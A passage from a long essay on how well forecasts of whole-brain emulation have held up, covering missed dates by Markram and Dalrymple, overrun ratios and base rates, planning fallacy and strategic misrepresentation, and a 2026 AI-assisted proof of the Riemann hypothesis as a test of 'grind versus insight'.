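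Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warned that these shares depended heavily on the model, and his own checks confirm it. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%, and the median moved to 2059. When he replaced the S-shaped curves for hardware, the best-measured input, with a plain exponential, the median moved half a century later, to 2115. The exponential gave a later date, even though it never levels off, because it followed the slow long-run trend and reflected little of the faster progress after 2000.

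The model is more useful for working out how progress would look under each bottleneck. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, people will see emulated animals years before anyone can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, the field may seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation.

Sandberg acknowledged that his neuroscience input was essentially a guess. To base it on how long comparable problems took, he would first have to know what kind of problem this is, and he expected that "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". He also included no limit on scanning funds, so funding affects his dates only through the computer budget.

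### Kurzweil's dates for the 2020s

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed much less for missing knowledge. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, in the same decade, tiny robots that would scan living brains from inside their blood vessels. He argued that brain scanning and brain modelling were improving exponentially, much as computers were, so knowledge would arrive on a similar schedule.

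His hardware estimate came from a simple multiplication, which Sandberg and Bostrom list alongside many others. In 1999 he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second:

$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ calculations per second}$$

Supercomputers passed that speed more than a decade ago, but neither the scanning robots nor a working model of a whole brain has followed. Kurzweil had in mind software that copied the workings of a scanned brain. Today's language models, which might generously be counted as software models of human intelligence, were instead trained mostly on text. Sandberg and Bostrom considered similar medical robots but declined to predict when they would arrive, which now looks like the better decision.

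### Forecasting from the data instead

By 2025 the emphasis had shifted from computers to measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues call existing models "severely data-constrained". Datasets that combine activity and wiring from the same animal are extremely rare, and even those usually lack the molecular detail needed to set a model's parameters. They also report that the field has no standard tests for an emulation and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on building one.

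Schons, the project lead for that report, gave dates and costs in his own essay:

| Brain | Cost | Date | With his error margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | About $100 million | 2029 to 2034 | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Up to $10 billion, and ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, and 20 to 50 years later |

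With the full margin, the first human emulation could slip to the late 2090s. The mouse and human dates also assume that somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. Schons calls both estimates "optimistic". He expects the human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

He based the date for small brains on dozens of conversations with experts and on "guesses informed by technological trendlines". One of his own trends suggests how optimistic the mouse date is. In the 1980s researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points. They can now record a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million data points. That is a 20,000-fold improvement in about 40 years, or tenfold every nine years. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would take 14 billion data points a second,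 700 times the present rate. At the historical pace, researchers would get there in the early 2050s:

$$9.3 \times \log_{10}(700) \approx 26 \text{ years}$$

The same calculation for a human brain gives a date in the early 2080s. These dates are optimistic because the trend doesn't account for neurons too deep in the brain for light to reach.

Schons agrees that recording a whole mammal brain neuron by neuron will stay out of reach for now. He is counting on researchers learning to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. He calls this approach "speculative" and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. His mouse date therefore depends largely on a discovery that may not happen, even though it comes with a budget.

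### What if human-level AI comes first?

Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2008 that AI might overtake brain emulation. They also thought that powerful AI could speed up neuroscience while removing some of the reasons to emulate a brain. The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation and the AI transition takes up both points. Its author broadly accepts Schons's dates but expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would be before the first human emulation.

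The memo's author then asks how quickly a very capable AI could finish the job. Software work such as tracing neurons would become almost free, but the physical work would still take time:

1. Researchers would need to learn how neurons change with experience. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure the result, and each batch takes one to three months to mature.
2. They would test the whole process on at least one mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and a mistake could not be undone.
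3. They would then scan a human brain. The memo estimates that doing this in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers.

The total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion, but more realistically over a year. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up every stage, because chemistry limits how fast much of the work can go.

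These support a minimum delay better than they support a specific date. A chemical step that takes weeks will probably still take weeks, no matter who plans it. But the memo's author doesn't know how many experiments the first step needs, and the cost could be about $100 million for a million measurements or $5–10 billion for 100 million measurements. These cost estimates are also rough calculations made largely with an AI model. The claim that even a superintelligent AI could not find a fundamentally faster way to scan a brain is weaker still, because it rests on the limits of the methods people have thought of so far.

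### Which inputs these models forecast well

Hardware was the easiest input to forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that computing trends were likely to continue because computers have a huge market that doesn't depend on brain research. The technologies specific to emulation have few researchers and unreliable funding, and Sandberg and Bostrom called them the hardest to predict.

Hardware forecasts can still go wrong, as the memory prices and Sandberg's two curves show, but their errors are often smaller than those from missing knowledge. The optimistic price trend was wrong by a factor of 200, or about 15 years at the slower rate of improvement. The choice between levels 4 and 6 shifts the forecast by 45 years at the same rate, and it was still unsettled when the 2025 report appeared, 17 years after the roadmap.

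Funding is hard to forecast for a different reason, since it depends on what a few agencies and donors decide. The LessWrong memo puts spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $25 million a year, Schons's $100 million for a fly or fish emulation would take four years to raise, even if every dollar went to it. His dates, like those for a mouse connectome, depend on somebody paying for the work. He could make them easier to score by giving two probabilities, one that the money arrives by a certain year and one that the emulation follows if it does.

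## How late the projects were, and why their dates were early

The table below lists the main dated claims by people who were building, funding or closely following these projects. It includes a promise Markram made in 2014, during the revolt against the Human Brain Project. *In Silico* (Hutton, 2021), the film-maker Noah Hutton's ten-year documentary following Markram, shows him saying that he would have "an exquisitely detailed reconstruction of the mouse brain" in four years, and that anyone who didn't think this at least possible had "their heads in the sand".

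| Made | Claim | Due | Kind | Claimant's stake | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Markram: detailed neocortex in five years | 2011 | Size | Directed Blue Brain | Missed; another team ran a mouse cortex in 2025 |
| 2006 | Markram: entire brain would "probably take the next decade" | 2016, or up to two decades later | Whole brain | Directed Blue Brain | Missed, but inside his margin until 2036 |
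| 2008 | Markram, according to Lehrer: complete rat brain "in the next two years" | 2010 | Whole brain | Directed Blue Brain | Missed |
| 2009 | Markram: a brain that can talk, "within 10 years" | 2019 | Whole brain | Directed Blue Brain and wanted more money | Missed |
| 2009 | Modha: near real-time human-scale run "may become possible" | 2019 | Size and speed | Led IBM's team | Size largely reached in 2012, speed missed |
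| 2011 | Dalrymple: worm finished in two to three years | 2014 | Whole brain | His own PhD research | Missed |
| 2011 | Kaufman: worm simulation "probably" within ten years | 2021 | Whole brain | None | Missed |
| 2013 | Markram: human brain at the cellular level within ten years | 2023 | Whole brain | Led a €1 billion project | Missed |
| 2013 | Human Brain Project: first versions of six platforms | 2016 | Tools | Contract with its funder | Met |
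| 2014 | Pasini: platforms for simulating whole mouse and human brains | 2020 and 2024 | Tools | Worked for the funder | Depends on the detail required |
| 2014 | Markram: "exquisitely detailed" mouse brain in four years | 2018 | Whole brain | Led a €1 billion project | Missed |
| 2014 | Diesmann: exascale computers, he hoped, within a decade | 2024 | Hardware | Wanted to use them | Met in 2022 |
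| 2016 | IARPA: cubic millimetre of cortex mapped in five years | 2021 | Map | Committed $100 million | First version three months late, few axons proofread |
| 2018 | *Of what use is connectomics*: fly connectome "within the next few years" | No year given | Map | Work in the field | Reached in 2024 |
| 2020 | Markram: first draft of a whole mouse brain | 2024 to 2028 | Whole brain | Directed Blue Brain | Arguable |
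| 2024 | Payne: mouse connectome "could happen in just five years" | 2029 | Map | Employer sought partners | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Eon: mouse brain emulation in two years | March 2028 | Whole brain | Start-up company | Not yet due |

The 2020 claim is arguable because Blue Brain's reference model of the mouse brain, finished in 2024, might count as a first draft.

The two map claims that have come due were met roughly on time, and the exascale computers and the first platforms also arrived roughly on schedule. Nobody met any of the seven whole-brain claims from 2006 to 2014 by its stated date. The claims also differed in more than the kind of milestone, since IARPA had already committed the money when it announced its target, and the mapping teams had a working method. Some of the easier milestones were also loosely defined. Richard Walker, who worked at Blue Brain, told Hutton he was certain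 the team could meet the target under discussion, but added, "The question is how good it is."

### How far over the promises have run

An unmet promise has no final delay yet, so one can calculate only a lower bound on how far it has overrun:

$$R \geq \frac{\text{years since the promise}}{\text{years promised}}$$

For the July 2009 TED talk, the formula gives 17.4 divided by 10, or about 1.7. The table shows this ratio for the five whole-brain promises made by people who meant to build the brain themselves. It leaves out Markram's 2006 promise because that promise had a very wide margin.

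| Promise | Years promised | Years so far | Overrun, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat brain, 2008 | 2 | 18.8 | 9.4 times |
| Human brain, 2009 | 10 | 17.4 | 1.7 times |
| Worm, 2011 | 3 | 15.1 | 5.0 times |
| Human brain, 2013 | 10 | 13.2 | 1.3 times |
| Mouse brain, 2014 | 4 | about 12 | 3 times |

Any of these figures could still grow, so it makes no sense to average them. But each true overrun is at least as large as its bound, so the median promise will take at least three times as long as promised. If Blue Brain's 2024 reference model counts as the promised mouse brain, that promise took ten years instead of four, and the median falls to 2.5 times the promised duration.

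For the same delay, a shorter promised time gives a larger ratio of elapsed to promised time. The worm simulation is about 12 years late and the simulation of a talking human brain about seven, but the worm's ratio is three times as large because Dalrymple promised a result much sooner.

The measured overrun also depends on the starting date. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues answer critics of their data on large projects by insisting on consistent baselines. Hutton called the Human Brain Project "another 10 year reset of the timeline". Measuring from 2013 cuts the overrun for Markram's simulated human brain from 1.7 to 1.3, but only because the starting date is later.

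For comparison, dams take 45% longer than planned on average, according to preliminary figures in Flyvbjerg (2014), *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*. At that rate, a dam planned to take ten years would take 14.5. But the average covers only completed dams. Nemaload and Blue Brain have both closed, so their ratios measure how much time has passed since their promises, not how long the teams would have needed.

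### A base rate from five promises

None of the five promises came true on time. It would be rash to conclude that the next one has no chance, and Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After five misses, the expected success rate is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^5\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^5\,dp} = \frac{0+1}{5+2} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%.$$

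This estimate is rough. Another common starting assumption, which adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each, gives 1 in 12. The true success rate could also be much higher, since even a rate of 45% would produce five misses in a row about 5% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the cases are not independent. Four of the five promises came from Markram and relied on much the same method. The 2013 promise nearly repeated the 2009 one. If all of Markram's promises count as one case and Dalrymple's as another, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 4.

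The sample may also be biased toward failures, because people are more likely to remember projects that missed their dates. Flyvbjerg describes the opposite bias in the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1967 that planners benefit from underestimating difficulties because they also underestimate their own creativity. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and admitted to a colleague that he had slanted his analysis "to emphasize unexpected successes".

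Missing cases probably matter less for whole-brain promises than they seem to, because people would have remembered a success such as a hologram of a simulated brain giving a TED talk in 2019. The missing cases are more likely to be modest targets that a team met without attracting attention, and projects that never announced a date. The 1 in 7 estimate therefore applies to bold promises of a whole brain, not to brain research in general. It is only a starting point, and the chance for Eon's mouse is far lower because of the number of microscopes needed.

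### Honest optimism or deliberate exaggeration

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy and attributed it to the inside view. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average. They took 55.5 days, a week longer than their average worst-case prediction.

Markram seems to have arrived at his ten-year date in much the same way. In May 2006 he told Boston University that Blue Brain was "probably going to outlive all of us". He recalled that his team was "emotionally prepared for failure" when it first ran thousands of model neurons together, but groups of neurons began firing in synchrony without anyone programming them to. By March 2008 he was telling Lehrer, "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us." He seems to have generalised from one early success. He also had a personal reason to hurry,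 because his son is autistic and he hoped the simulation would help.

Planners can correct for optimism. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes how NASA's managers rejected their engineers' first estimate of $10 billion for the Apollo programme because it assumed everything would work. The engineers raised it to $13 billion, the managers raised it again to $20 billion, and Apollo came in on budget.

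But some planners don't want to correct their estimates, because they deliberately gave a low cost or an early date to win approval. This is called strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that error could not explain the underestimated costs. They thought the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". An engineer told a consultant who worked on such forecasts, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Megaprojects usually cost at least $1 billion and include big-science projects. About nine in ten go over budget, and only about one in ten finishes on schedule.

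These figures alone don't prove that anyone lied, since an honest optimist would err in the same direction. Flyvbjerg suspected deception mainly because the overruns had stayed just as large for decades, when honest forecasters should have learned from them. Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo replied in 2003 that even experts may not learn from their own mistakes or other people's. After further discussions, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that both explanations hold. Honest optimism should dominate in small projects, and deliberate distortion should matter more as the money and political pressure grow.

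By that rule, the Human Brain Project is highly suspect. But its formal 2010 proposal gave no date for a simulated human brain, and someone trying to deceive the funder would presumably have put the date there, where the funder was sure to read it. However, Markram did repeat the claim in public in 2012, while the project was a finalist for the funding.

Calling his dates lies would require evidence that he privately expected later ones. No scene in Hutton's film clearly shows this, but one near the end comes close. Markram and his colleagues discuss whether to give 2030, 2040 or 2050 as the date for something the film doesn't clearly identify. One of them proposes 2040 as "a good compromise for everybody". Markram explains the appeal of 2050 by saying, "When you say 2050, it just makes people think beyond the boundaries." They were choosing a date at least partly for its effect on an audience.

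### Promises as tools

Researchers in the sociology of expectations treat bold dates like these less as predictions than as a way to gather resources. A bold date can persuade laboratories to cooperate, companies to build computers and governments to fund the work, and other countries may then start their own programmes to avoid falling behind. Strategic misrepresentation requires the speaker to hide a more honest estimate, but a promise can attract resources even if the speaker has never made such an estimate.

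Markram came close to describing his dates this way. "You have to put an urgency onto something," he told Hutton. If the work took a year longer, he said, that would "not change the trajectory". The theory may also explain why the 2013 promise was for exactly ten years, the same length as the European grant. Its weakness is that almost any failed promise can look like a tool afterwards. Some people will also take the date literally, as Hutton did when, at 22, he planned ten years of filming around Markram's.

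His decision also shows how the press selects early dates. He had wanted to make a documentary about neuroscience, but every scientist he could find said the deepest answers might be centuries away, so he thought it a poor idea for a film until he saw the TED talk. Sebastian Seung, in his book extract in Scientific American, called Markram's promise "a sound bite that traveled around the world". Markram's earlier remark that the project would probably outlive everyone got much less attention.

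Selection can make public dates too early even if nobody lies and forecasters are right on average. Suppose five teams estimate that a task will take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and it will actually take 30. If a journalist or a funder picks the boldest team, the public hears a date that is 20 years too early. Flyvbjerg calls the equivalent in construction "survival of the unfittest". Officials approve the projects that look best on paper, and these tend to have the most unrealistic estimates.

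The same selection can happen before anyone talks to a journalist. In a study of AI forecasts written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser cites a concern that optimists are more likely to enter a field and that shorter predictions are more likely to be published. He adds that people with no real idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because an earlier date seems unreasonable without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident. Markram's prediction of ten years is at the early end of that range.

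But selection doesn't explain why, in less than two years, the same man changed his estimate from "outlive all of us" to ten years.

### What the worm project shows

The worm project is the best test of these explanations because so little money was involved. Dalrymple made his promise in the comments of an online forum, added probabilities that could only embarrass him if he was wrong, and agreed that he was probably committing the planning fallacy. If early dates came mainly from the pursuit of large grants, he should have been more careful than Markram. But his promise has overrun by at least five times, far more than either of Markram's ten-year promises about the human brain.

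Dalrymple did have something to gain. 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple On Project NEMALOAD* (2013) reports that he signed a research grant agreement with the Thiel Foundation in 2012, the year after his forecasts. Still, a forum comment that readers can easily check is an unlikely way to raise money. Kaufman's date was also too early, and he had no worm project.

People can therefore predict very early dates without a large prize at stake. This fits the rule that Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed on, but it doesn't clear Markram of exaggerating, because optimism and exaggeration can reinforce each other in a big project. It also doesn't rule out selection, since people still discuss Dalrymple's forecasts partly because they were so confident.

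The timing of Markram's claims gives slightly more evidence about why his dates were early. He was already promising a talking computer in March 2008, before the European Commission decided in 2009 to fund its flagships, so the €1 billion prize can't have motivated the date he gave, although Blue Brain needed funders too. By July 2019 he had lost control of the Human Brain Project, and the statement he sent The Atlantic for *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) included no time frame. He may have become more cautious, or he may no longer have needed a bold date.

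Honest optimism probably explains much of the error in every case, and selection explains why these particular dates became famous. The pursuit of money probably made the largest promises bolder, but nobody can say by how much because four of the five promises came from one person.

### Was the missing money to blame?

Some of the people involved say the dates assumed money that never came. Eilif Muller, who ran simulations at Blue Brain, told Hutton that Markram "did say if you give me enough money" he could reconstruct the brain in ten years. Hutton answered in his narration that he didn't remember any mention of money in the TED talk.

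Muller has a point, because Markram stated the condition publicly only seven weeks after the talk. "I absolutely believe it is technically and biologically possible," he said in Lab News' *Replica brain possible* (2009). "The only uncertainty is financial." But his statement makes the forecast itself look worse, because he ruled out any technical or biological doubt.

He has named a different main obstacle almost every time. In 2008 it was computers, in 2009 money, in 2019 "political resistance (non-scientific)", and in 2020 data. All four probably slowed him down. A date with no conditions attached, however, is a bet that none of them will. If each had a 70% chance of causing no serious delay, independently of the others, the chance that all four went well would be

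$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%.$$

The projects did receive much of their funding. The Human Brain Project got about 60% of its planned budget. The Swiss government kept renewing Blue Brain's funding, and 140 people were still working there in 2019, according to The Atlantic. More money would have bought a larger simulation, but not necessarily one that could talk.

Dalrymple's case is stronger, since he said a million dollars would have kept his project alive, but money wasn't the only problem. *A History and Pre-History of OpenWorm*, by OpenWorm, dates Nemaload from September 2011 to October 2013, although other accounts have Dalrymple leaving in 2012. By OpenWorm's dates, the project lasted about two years, the low end of his estimate, without producing a simulation. The review *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* quotes a description of a 2020 workshop talk, which it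 attributes to Dalrymple. The speaker reportedly blamed technical constraints for the failure and thought that by 2020 people could in theory build the necessary technology, but that nobody was interested in it.

If we accept the defence for the worm and both human-brain promises, we should drop those three from the sample rather than count them as successes. That leaves only the rat and the mouse, with no successes in two attempts, and Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 7.

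A forecast of "ten years, if somebody pays" leaves out how likely the funding is. Suppose a project leader estimates a 90% chance of success with full funding, a 30% chance of getting that funding, and no chance of success without it. The chance of a simulated brain by the promised date is then $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$.

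## Progress by understanding and progress by scaling

Money buys some kinds of progress much more reliably than others. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) called the reliable kind "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, and the other kind "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. They thought people predict grind quite well, at least when the estimate comes from outside the project. For example, announced release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. They thought it was much harder to predict when insights would come, as with two open problems, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP.

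They named brain emulation as one of the few routes to AI whose supporters had made a convincing case that it needed only grind. Fourteen years later, nobody has emulated a brain, but the Riemann hypothesis has been proved with AI.

### How much of brain emulation was grind?

Armstrong and Sotala had the 2008 roadmap in mind, and its failure to produce an emulation so far doesn't refute their argument. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classed emulation as a "plan", a claim that something will work if somebody decides to do it, and nobody has paid for the whole plan. The parts that most resembled grind have also gone fairly well, since researchers completed the fly connectome and computers kept getting faster.

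But the plan also required new understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that researchers could not work out how much detail a model needs, or how to read a neuron's properties from a scan, just by adding more microscopes. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have judged the plan by its best-understood steps.

### How AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Mathematicians know roughly how many primes to expect in any long stretch, and the zeros of the zeta function describe how the actual number of primes deviates from that expectation. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann guessed that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½. If he was right, the deviations are as small as they can be.

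Shortly before the proof, number theorists saw no way to approach the problem. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says, "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen". James Maynard of Oxford, who had recently helped make the biggest advance on the problem in decades, had no good idea how to start.

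On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased Claude model. The AI's written explanation is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Volunteers checked it within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how:

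1. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted and stored in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly the Mathlib statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

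None of this required anyone to understand the argument. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested", and its title puts the Riemann result last. By contrast, people can still argue about whether Markram met his 2008 target for the rat column.

### Did the proof refute Armstrong and Sotala?

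The proof surprised almost everyone. Häggström reports that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just days before, and that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 the previous month. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far later than 2026.

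This fits what Armstrong and Sotala wrote, because they had said that insight was hard to date and needed much wider error bars. They did offer one clue, that a problem as old as the Riemann hypothesis was probably not about to be solved. A simple rule turns that clue into a number. If today is a random moment in the period during which a problem stays open, then a problem that has been open for $T$ years has a chance of

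$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

of being solved in the next $t$ years. In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, so the rule gave about an 8% chance of a solution within 14 years. That was a reasonable forecast at the time, even though the unlikely outcome happened.

The rule uses only the problem's age, and by November 2026 its estimates were much too low. For a 40-day window it gives 0.07%. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude, asked about a window of that length, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". By then, being asked the question was itself a hint that a proof might already exist. Claude's answer didn't reflect that, and was about as low as if it had been based only on the problem's age.

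Better evidence was available. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed but found a related new result. Häggström recounts that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Those results were good reasons to move well away from 0.05%, though they didn't supply a date.

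The proof complicates the distinction between grind and insight. Alpöge contributed ideas of his own, including combining two approaches in a simpler setting, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A company had built a general AI system, mostly by means unrelated to prime numbers, and that system supplied much of the insight. Armstrong and Sotala treated grind and insight as alternative routes to AI and didn't consider that grind might produce a machine that has insights.

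Insight can also be easier to forecast in bulk. Armstrong and Sotala explained the steady growth of computing power as the average of many engineers' efforts, and the same could apply to theorems. Suppose that 100 famous problems each have a 5% chance of being solved this year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one falls is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%,$$

even though nobody can say which. In practice the problems are not independent, because one better model may solve many of them at once. Progress then arrives in bursts, as it did on 6 October.

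P versus NP, the other example from 2012, is the still-open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets put the chance of an answer before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. He thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction. If news about a different problem can multiply an estimate by ten in a week, neither figure can have been based on much evidence.

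Forecasts of insight also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems including the Riemann hypothesis. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. A proof counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. The most famous AI proof so far wouldn't settle this question, because Alpöge guided Claude and released code.

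### Why AI developers didn't need to understand their models

Language models improved quickly partly because their developers could measure every mistake. During training, a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$ reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment $x_t$. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

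If the model gave the right word a 20% chance, that word adds 1.61 to the sum. At 40% it would have added only 0.92. Calculus shows which way to nudge each of the billions of numbers to lower the loss, and the software makes a small change in that direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The software repeats this step an enormous number of times, and nobody has to know what a particular number in the model is for.

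Blue Brain's team could compare its model's activity with experiments, but had no comparable score for how far the whole model was from a working brain. IBM could measure even less. Between 2007 and 2009 it made its models 200 times larger, with no way to measure whether the larger ones were any closer to a cat's brain.

The second difference, which probably matters more, is that an AI developer can use any set of weights that performs the task, while someone emulating a brain needs that brain's weights, or at least weights that respond to new situations as the brain would. If two neurons always fire together, as in the earlier example, many pairs of weights fit the recording equally well, so someone emulating the brain can't tell from the recording which pair is right.

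A proof is like a language model in this respect, because any valid proof will do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". One proof can't establish a claim that broad, but Yudkowsky is right to focus on whether a result can be definitely tested, and nobody yet has such a test for a simulated mouse.

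### The Bitter Lesson and scaling laws

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for scaling in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that this helped at first but later held back progress. In his account, general methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually worked better. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

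Sutton picked his examples after the results were known, and scaling also depended on new ideas. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates only from 2017. His lesson is also about which methods work best, and it doesn't predict when they will reach any milestone.

Scaling laws come closer to a forecast. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power $C$, provided that they also enlarge the model and its training data:

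$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Using ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of the measured trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the details by showing that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments. It beat a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power.

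Even so, scaling laws made real predictions possible. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of computer code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, according to its 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report". The company also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict, so it couldn't tell from the predicted loss everything the model would be able to do.

More recent gains came partly from a different kind of error signal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model on problems whose answers a simple program could check, rewarding correct answers without showing the model how to reason. Its accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The method used computing power in a new way rather than just using more of it, and the earlier scaling laws for predicting text had not forecast it.

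In 2019, it was easier to foresee a result like the Riemann proof than to foresee when it would come. Häggström recalls an essay the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that year about GPT-2, a language model that couldn't reliably count past five. Alexander guessed that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing could do simple sums, then imagined giving it the P versus NP problem with almost unlimited resources. He was thinking about scaling in the right way, but he didn't say when such results would come. We also can't tell from one proof how much of the progress since then came from larger models and how much from new training methods.

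### Training a brain model on recordings

Some neuroscientists have now borrowed the AI method. Stanford's model of a mouse's visual cortex and its planned human model both rely on training a network to predict brain recordings. The difference between the predictions and the recordings is the error signal that Blue Brain lacked. This approach should improve steadily with more data, and its builders can measure the improvement.

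At first sight the data look sufficient. Blue Brain's wiring model of the mouse neocortex had 88 billion synapses. Chinchilla learned from 20 word fragments for each of its adjustable numbers, and at the same ratio the mouse model would need about 1.8 trillion data points. Researchers can already record a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{12}}{2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{per second}} \approx 90{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

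or about a day. But most of those data points repeat one another, since a neuron's activity changes little in a twentieth of a second and many neurons fire together. They also leave out the neurons that nobody recorded, so a day would probably not be enough.

Progress with this method is also weak evidence that an emulation is getting closer, because a model can predict the brain's activity well without simulating its parts.

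### The brain as a yardstick for computing

A separate group of forecasters estimated how much computing a brain does, without trying to simulate one, and predicted that AI would arrive around the time computers could do as much.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina. In a 1998 paper he estimated that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so

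$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second.}$$

Hans Moravec expected affordable machines to reach this speed in the 2020s, and they did. Two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together rent for about $4 an hour, are enough. A decade before he made that forecast, he had used a figure of $10^{13}$ operations per second in his book *Mind Children* and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI didn't follow.

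Armstrong and Sotala called such forecasts "Moore's law hence AI" and objected that the forecasters treat AI as pure grind. The argument works only if the forecaster first shows that no new insight is needed, and many forecasters skip that step.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to do better in a long draft report in 2020. She saw that training a system takes far more computing than running it, so she estimated the training. She also counted algorithmic progress, which lowers the amount required each year. AI capable of transforming the world becomes affordable in the first year when

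$$\text{largest budget} \times \text{operations per dollar} \geq \text{operations needed for training.}$$

Biology supplied the right-hand side. Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Idea | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
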